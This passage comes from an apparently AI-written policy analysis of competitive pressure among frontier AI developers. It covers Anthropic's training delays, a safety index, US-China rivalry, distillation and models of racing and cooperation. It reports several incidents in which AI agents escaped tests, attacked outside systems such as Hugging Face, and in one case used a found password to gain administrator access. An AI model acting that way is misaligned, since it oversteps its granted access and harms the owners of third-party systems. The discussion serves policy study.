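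Anthropic lost more from a later delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If so, Anthropic accepted a commercial loss in the same year it dropped its pledge to pause.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. In September, however, Amodei had argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened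 to it, so the attack may have influenced the delay even if it was not the immediate cause.

Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, while an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth.

Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, and that revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If all this growth came from new models and the delay shifted it by six weeks, Anthropic would lose about 16% of its revenue, or roughly $2.6 billion in a quarter that would otherwise bring in $16.8 billion. This rough estimate is probably too high, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models and Anthropic may catch up on part of the work.

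Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it. The company also released two new models on 9 November. But it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If those people stay in their new jobs, the transfer may slow Anthropic more than the delay does.

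Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt, but Anthropic decides which projects qualify, so outsiders can't easily tell how much research the rule stops.

Part of the delay also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that in October the company told investors it was postponing pre-training for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property. Stolen weights could give criminals an unprotected model, but they could also give a competitor a product that cost billions of dollars to develop, so even a company with no concern for the public would want to guard them. In November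 Amodei added alignment work to the explanation, and that work is harder to explain by commercial interest.

Tech Trenches raises a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. It still believes that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the price doesn't show whether investors thought the delay was costly.

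### Comparing developers

If competitive pressure were the main cause of carelessness, the companies under the most pressure should be the least careful. The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, allows a rough check. For the edition of December 2025, the institute gathered evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. It covered six areas:

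- how they assess risks,
- harms from current models,
- safety frameworks,
- plans for controlling much more capable systems,
- governance and accountability,
- information sharing.

Outside experts graded each company in each area on the A-to-F scale used in American schools, and the institute averaged these grades into an overall grade.

Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more capable systems.

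Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI, while Google and Meta can fall back on advertising. Anthropic scored higher than both even though it is under more pressure by that measure, so differences in this kind of pressure don't explain the ranking.

A company that is behind may also feel more pressure than one that is ahead, whatever its other income. Meta and xAI have spent much of the past few years trying to catch up, and the ranking fits this explanation better than it fits dependence on AI revenue. But the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes people take more risks, and eight companies are too few to separate the effect of being behind from the companies' other differences.

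The index also rewards companies that disclose more, because reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. A high grade doesn't guarantee safety. Agents from both of the companies with the best grades broke into outside systems in 2026. Companies with lower grades may have had fewer such incidents, or may have detected or disclosed fewer.

### Other explanations

Several of these incidents involved plain mistakes. Anthropic's filing describes four models that reached real computer systems because a testing partner had left internet access on, despite instructions to turn it off. One of them found a stored password and gained administrator access. OpenAI's September incident also began with a configuration error. Rushing makes mistakes more likely, but careful organisations make them too, so blaming competition would require evidence that managers had skipped a check or overruled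 a warning to save time.

Cost and inexperience could explain some of the shorter tests and late reports. Skilled testers are scarce, and evaluations use computing power that even a company without competitors would rather use for other things. xAI was founded in 2023 and may have lacked the staff to write a safety report. If inexperience is the cause, a company's reports should be late less often as it gains staff, even if competition increases.

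Leadership probably also matters a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic face similar investors and customers but have made different promises, and a company's conduct can change from year to year. thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and that outside forces may also compel a decision in ways that are hard to see.

Legal risk may explain some of the restraint. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them could sue, and a company that kept training the same kind of model in the same environment would have a hard time defending itself in court. A company with no competitors would therefore also have had a good reason to pause after July.

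Some critics suspect that the companies announce delays for publicity or to encourage laws that would burden smaller competitors. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that also asked Congress for regulation. But calls for restraint can also hurt a company, as the fall in AI stocks in September suggests. According to Martin, Altman said at the time that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, although Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic's offering. As with the training pauses, real safety concerns and commercial motives could lead to the same decision.

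The public record can't show how much more careful any of these companies would have been without rivals. Every frontier developer has rivals, so there is none to use as a comparison, and the known cases are not a representative sample. Companies announce their pauses, but the public usually learns about shortened tests only if an employee risks their job by talking. A count of pauses and shortcuts would therefore depend on publicity and leaks as much as on caution.

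Evaluators inside the companies could collect better evidence by recording how long each test was planned to take before a rival announced a release, and how long it actually took. If companies repeatedly cut tests short after such announcements, but not at other times, competition would be the most likely reason. thezvi writes that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

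## Rivalry and safety cooperation between the United States and China

The American government describes its rivalry with China as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and, according to Arbel and Tokson, opens by claiming that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. Whether China is in the same race matters for safety, because "China won't slow down" is probably the most common argument in the United States against slowing AI development.

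### Whether both countries are in the same race

China's main AI programmes emphasise applying the technology. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the newer "AI Plus" Initiative are meant to build AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. But the 2017 plan also set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

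Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the race description obscures differences between the two countries. Private investment drives American AI, which leads in large models and agents, while state planning has more influence in China, which leads in "physical AI", such as robots.

Most Chinese developers also publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Developers elsewhere had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026, and this use helps Alibaba improve the originals. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would be unlikely to want its companies to give their best models to everyone. But giving models away is also a sensible commercial strategy for companies that are behind, and Beijing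 could stop it once the models seem dangerous enough.

Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the leading American models, whatever their government wants. In June 2026 a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The two countries compete in products and in economic and military strength, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing for a decisive lead in superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is.

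### The case for staying ahead and the case against racing

Supporters of a long American lead often argue that it lets developers be cautious, as a larger gap between teams does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, wants to extend the lead to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. It recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and more help for companies defending against distillation.

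Anthropic makes a similar argument with two scenarios for 2028. In the more hopeful one, the United States has protected its advantage in computing power, disrupted Chinese distillation and helped democracies adopt AI faster. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it for the sake of caution. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer. Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. American observers treat ambitious Chinese plans as achievements, or see one impressive factory and assume the rest of the country is like it. If each new worry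 increases the lead that feels safe, the United States will never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

The researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could discourage caution and cooperation even if no race existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since questioned whether China is racing to AGI. Arbel and Tokson warn that such talk can create a race through a security dilemma, in which each state takes steps to defend itself, the other sees those steps as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less secure.

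American export controls on chips may slow China for years while making it more determined to do without American technology. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain, and the controls are an obvious reason for that. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own. He also thought China's chips were probably many years behind, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

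Correcting a mistaken belief may not end a race it started. Once China has built chip factories and military systems in response, Americans have good reason to fear them.

### How politicians use the race against regulation

American politicians from both parties have warned about losing to China, and several have used the warning to oppose regulation or caution. Arbel and Tokson collect a number of examples:

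- In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on AI, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules.
- The Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing barriers to AI development and cutting "red tape".
- Advertisements for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand.
- Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment.

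Hegseth's statement is the most direct, since he accepts less caution in exchange for speed. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Trump has continued to make this argument while negotiating with China. In September 2026 he agreed with President Xi Jinping on a system for warning each other about AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected any global regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

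Xi's public position sounds more favourable to limits. On 19 November he told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But a country that is behind in AI has a selfish reason to support limits that would mostly bind the country ahead. China's ministries also objected to new American chip rules that week, so Beijing doesn't welcome every measure that would slow AI development.

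Competition with China is a weak argument against safety rules that would barely slow American developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists what the leading American proposals would require. Large developers would publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could. These duties seem unlikely to delay progress by months. Fear of losing the race also hasn't stopped the White House from acting when a danger seemed immediate. After Mythos showed how much damage a model might do through hacking, the administration began in effect to approve frontier models before release, according to *China's Mythos Moment*. Competition is a more serious argument against proposals to slow AI development itself.

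### How far behind China is

By most estimates, the best Chinese models are six to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests, and finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours estimates the gap at six and a half months.

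The true gap may be larger, because these estimates compare publicly available models. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

Others think the gap is smaller. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to be only three to six months behind, although it credits the United States with five times as much computing power. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

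The 3% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months earlier, scored 145, less than 6% lower. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, five months before Qwen3-Max came out.

### How Chinese developers learn from American ones

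Opponents of an American slowdown often assume that China would carry on at its present speed and eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk disputes this because part of China's speed comes from following the United States. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to reduce wind resistance. Chinese developers can draft in several ways:

- They can distil American models. Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat this as a breach of their terms of service. CNAS (2026), a think tank, points out that developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.
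- They can copy methods that American developers have shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.
- They can wait for prices to fall. American developers pay a premium for new datasets and for practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which often go on sale to others for much less a few months later.
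- They can pick up ideas from blog posts, conversations and researchers who change jobs, or rely on spies to steal secrets or weights.

ChinaTalk estimates how much drafting helps China, starting from a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks the other channels cut it a little further, and concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

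The second figure is much less certain than the first. It relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1, and other estimates of the benefit vary widely. It also depends heavily on the ratio of computing power. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months works out to 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, a fivefold advantage would produce a lead of only about 7.5 months. That is close to the actual gap, so drafting would account for little of the difference.

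The AI Futures Project's figure of a fivefold advantage seems to compare whole countries, but each country divides its chips among many companies and uses. A comparison of leading developers is probably more relevant to who has the best model.

Some people doubt that China would lose much without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese experts could write training data of the same quality, though more slowly and at greater cost. According to the post, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. If so, ending distillation would raise Chinese developers' costs but would not necessarily delay them by many months.

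### What might happen if the United States slowed down

ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what American developers can use, for instance by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. Each step in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last, so developers lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. The table extends the institute's estimate by assuming that each halving costs the same 3.25 months. The last two columns give the American lead in months:

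| Computing power American developers keep | Advantage over Chinese developers | If drafting always recovers half the lead | If drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16 times | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 times | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 4 times | 3.3 | 0 |

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under such restrictions, but probably not all of it. The figures in the table are consistent with this if developers give up half of their computing power, but a larger cut could erase the lead if drafting remained as valuable as it is now.

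Unlike a one-off cut, a freeze on American computing power would set the United States back another few months each time China's computing power doubled. The calculation relies on past trends. If AI systems begin to speed up research dramatically, a country that restricts their use could fall behind much faster than the table implies.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer to test them. Suppose the Americans now release models two months after finishing them, and are seven months ahead in public models and nine months ahead overall. They then wait an extra six months before each release:

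- If Chinese progress depends entirely on released American models, Chinese developers also slip by six months. The public gap remains seven months, and the overall gap grows to 15.
- If it doesn't depend on those models at all, the public gap shrinks to one month, and the overall gap remains nine.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and China doesn't overtake the United States in either case. But a public gap of one month would matter to American companies, because their customers could get almost equally good models from China for less. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose some revenue, but doesn't think all of it would go to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk also notes that holding models back isn't pacing. Nor does holding them back give much protection against attacks by unreleased models, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

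Delaying a model's release also can't stop a spy from stealing its weights beforehand, so longer delays would need better security.

### Early evidence from new restrictions

New restrictions introduced in late 2026 may show how much Chinese developers depend on the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

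Distillers can get around these defences. Grey-market resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Rivals can also train on an agent's actions, which remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A developer who uses Claude to write software, for example, can see each edit it makes and each test it runs.

The US government has restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for certain foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In guidance issued on 1 December, the department told some operators already renting to Chinese companies that they would need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship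 Chinese SI models* (2026).

Some Chinese developers already seem to be struggling. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on the new defences against distillation. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

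These reports support ChinaTalk's view that Chinese progress depends partly on the United States, but they don't show how much. A delayed model may still be good, and the sources may be guessing. The effects of restricting distillation and computing power are also hard to separate. Chan told VOA that defences against distillation mainly delay smaller updates, while limits on computing power affect the long training runs behind flagship models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the quality of its Kimi K3 model and credits design changes.

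The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether these systems can sustain long training runs.

If the restrictions work, they will lengthen the American lead, so the United States could cut more computing power in a slowdown without falling behind. But Chinese developers would already be learning less from American models, so holding back new ones would slow them down less. On balance, a moderate American slowdown probably wouldn't give China the lead within a year or two. A freeze lasting years might, unless China also accepted it.

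### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals can work together on safety without trusting each other much. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say that such efforts helped arms control agreements to progress. They ask how joint work on AI safety could go wrong:

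- It could make AI more capable, as work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) has done.
- It could reveal secrets. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon contains information about such weapons.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

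Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research and find that two may be particularly suitable, verification mechanisms and protocols. Verification mechanisms let one party check another's claims about its AI systems, and protocols are agreed procedures for handling them. Applied to some possible joint projects, their criteria suggest the following:

| Joint project | Main danger |
| --- | --- |
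| Agreeing how to report an accident | Small, if reports leave out how the model works |
| Checking the size of a training run | Inspectors may learn about data centres, but don't need the model's weights |
| Building a shared testing platform | Hidden backdoors |
| Writing a test for help with biological weapons | Exposes weapons knowledge |
| Improving training from human feedback | Gives both sides better products |

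Bucknall and colleagues assess the dangers of cooperation in each area but not its benefits, and a project can be safe to share because it achieves very little. Verification looks both safe to cooperate on and useful, since neither country would accept a limit on AI development for long if it couldn't check that the other was complying.

### The dialogue agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss some forms of safety cooperation. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The discussion did not cover chip controls, and Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

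Five days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

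A fact sheet is one government's written account, not a signed agreement. China published its own statement, which called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Both governments have therefore committed in writing to talking, but neither has promised to limit or delay anything.

A warning channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of American agents broke out of a test and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the US government was responsible. A quick explanation might stop Beijing from retaliating. But the developer would have to notice in time and tell its own government, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

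Officials have described more cooperation than the published commitments include. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing procedures resemble the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour, as long as neither side has to hand over its tests for weapons knowledge.

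Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second wording would allow machines to make many smaller decisions on their own.

The Chinese account in Global Times includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control, but no agreement about the military. If Bessent's version is right, the agreement goes further than Xi and President Biden did in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

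Trump said that he and Xi had also agreed on the value of at least minimal guardrails. When asked what these would be, he said they hadn't got into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen, but its four points concerned strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

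Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remain. A consultant told the newspaper that both sides might prefer to begin with something easier, such as farm trade. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

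### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes can also test a rival country's models without that country's help, provided the developer makes them available. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber capabilities.

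The two institutes also belong to a wider international network, which launched in November 2024 without China. Its members have jointly tested how models behave in different languages and how safely they act as agents. These exercises help explain why testers in different countries can get different results from the same model.

The network has no legal power to make a company submit a model for testing, delay a release or fix a fault, so it depends on members' own laws or on companies' consent. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of its release. If the British and American testers had found something alarming in that time, they could have warned the public and asked Moonshot to wait, but they couldn't have forced it to.

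## Agreements among companies to slow down or share safety work

Companies can agree with one another to take steps that a government institute may have no power to demand, such as submitting a model to testing or waiting before training the next one. Some of these promises are much riskier than others. A company loses little by publishing a safety method when its rivals publish nothing, but it may lose its place in the market if it stops training and they carry on.

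### What each kind of agreement asks of a competitor

Companies usually give up less by publishing safety methods than by cooperating in other ways, though a method can turn out to be worth more than its inventors expected. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a safety method that developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which chatbot companies later used to make their products more helpful.

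Sharing information about incidents is more delicate, because a report can embarrass a company or reveal how its model works. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, but outsiders can't see how much they share. The largest developers seem to have stayed in contact. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

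In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published what they found, including unflattering results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models without a law or regulator requiring it. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased system or risk delaying a launch.

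Outside evaluators embedded in a company see much more, including how it trains its models. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and they have started work there. OpenAI has promised to match that commitment. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. A company can show an evaluator things it would never show a competitor, so this arrangement may be easier than mutual testing to extend to secret projects.

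Agreements to limit speed require the most from companies, and no group of frontier developers has announced one. The closest thing is a conditional promise. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in June 2026, which Tech Trenches dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That criticism is too harsh if the promise helps persuade other developers to slow down, but the promise doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until they do.

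### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They are easiest to understand through the rule for the two-developer game, in which *p* is the probability that the other developer will be careful. A developer should be careful if

*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (rushing alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both rush).

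Each condition changes one part of this:

- High trust raises *p*.
- A large shared upside raises the payoff when both are careful.
- Low exposure means that being careful alone isn't too costly.
- A low advantage means that rushing alone doesn't gain much.
- A large shared downside lowers the payoff when both rush.

Suppose a developer gets 5 if it and its rival are both careful, 4 if it rushes alone, 2 if both rush and 0 if it is careful alone. It should then be careful only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will be too. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of being careful lowers this threshold to 50%. For example, if a developer that is careful alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because some customers reward it, an even chance that the rival will be careful is enough.

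Companies can work on whichever condition for cooperation is easiest to change. Exchanging accident reports needs little trust, because a company loses little if the others don't share theirs. A company could lose a lot by pausing for a long time while the others keep working, so companies might start with a short pause and extend it if the others comply.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their development to oversight, and reward those that follow safety standards. Correcting a misconception takes very few resources, but if companies are right to believe that their rivals will race regardless, oversight or rewards are needed.

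In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how hiring can reward responsible practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of how much recruits care. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which benefits when people believe his account.

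### How much a common rule might slow a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how a limit on all three AI developers in a race would change that race. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research. It chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers, and keeps that split throughout.

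A catastrophe ends every developer's business, whoever causes it. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a prize worth half the industry's value, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals that are tied has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

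Now take a developer that is considering one more month of delay. The month costs it about 2.75% of what it expects to earn, 0.25% because the money comes later and 2.5% because its odds of winning fall. Let *V* be the amount by which a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) if all three developers waited. If only one waits, the hazard falls by *V*/3. It will therefore wait only if

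*V*/3 > 2.75%, so *V* > 8.25%.

Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, all three developers wait together. Nobody's odds change, so each loses only 0.25% by waiting a month, and all of *V* counts. They keep waiting until another month would lower the hazard by less than 0.25%.

The 2.5% comes from the contest for the prize. The division by three is the externality, because a developer that waits also protects the other two and gets nothing for it. Together they are much worse than either alone:

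| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The strictest version of the rule is nearly a halt, since it leaves less than a thousandth of computing power for capability research. Progress still continues because computing power in the model doubles every six months.

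If only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to just 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what the common rule achieves. The two that keep racing still produce their own hazard, which the careful developer cannot reduce. They slow down a little because each is now more likely to win, so extra speed gains it slightly less.

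Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the value of an early lead so that the developers would choose to race at that speed. Because both figures are scenario assumptions, the model can't show that racing is this fast or this dangerous. It shows the effect of the common rule under those assumptions. If Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe under racing instead, the rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then explains less than half of the difference on average, so the externality matters more.

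The most important assumption may be that time makes AI safer. In the main scenario, each extra month of safety research lowers the remaining hazard by about 8%. If developers learned nothing in that month, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule wouldn't slow them down. Similarly, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then, but that there is a great deal to study in current models.

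Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the developers in Gan's model can't respond to one another once the race has begun. A voluntary agreement to slow down therefore fails in Gan's model, because each developer gains by breaking it. The common rule also takes only the developers into account. The public's losses from a catastrophe would be a reason for a stricter rule, while what people would lose by waiting for new medicines would be a reason for a looser one.

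### Why publishing everything would slow the race

Gan also finds that three developers would slow to the pace of the common rule, without any agreement on speed, if each published every capability finding immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge, so extra research would not help any of them win the prize. A developer that cut its research enough to delay the shared frontier by a month would reduce the hazard by the full *V* and lose only 0.25% from the delay, the same as under the common rule.

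Real releases are very different from those in the model. A developer that publishes a method six months after using it has had a six-month head start, and research that it never publishes gives it a lasting one. The model leaves out foreign developers, who can read the findings too. It also leaves out criminals who might use what the developers publish, because it treats the danger as AI that escapes control.

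An agreement to publish everything would also be hard to enforce. The more other companies published, the more one company could gain by keeping a good idea secret, and nobody could easily prove that it had done so. Gan's result still suggests that openness slows a race only when it removes the reward for being first. Releasing an older model while keeping the current method secret does little to remove that reward.

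### What people have proposed and signed

In 2026, company employees and executives put forward several plans for slowing AI development, and six companies signed an accord on safety:

| | Who has to comply | What it limits | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
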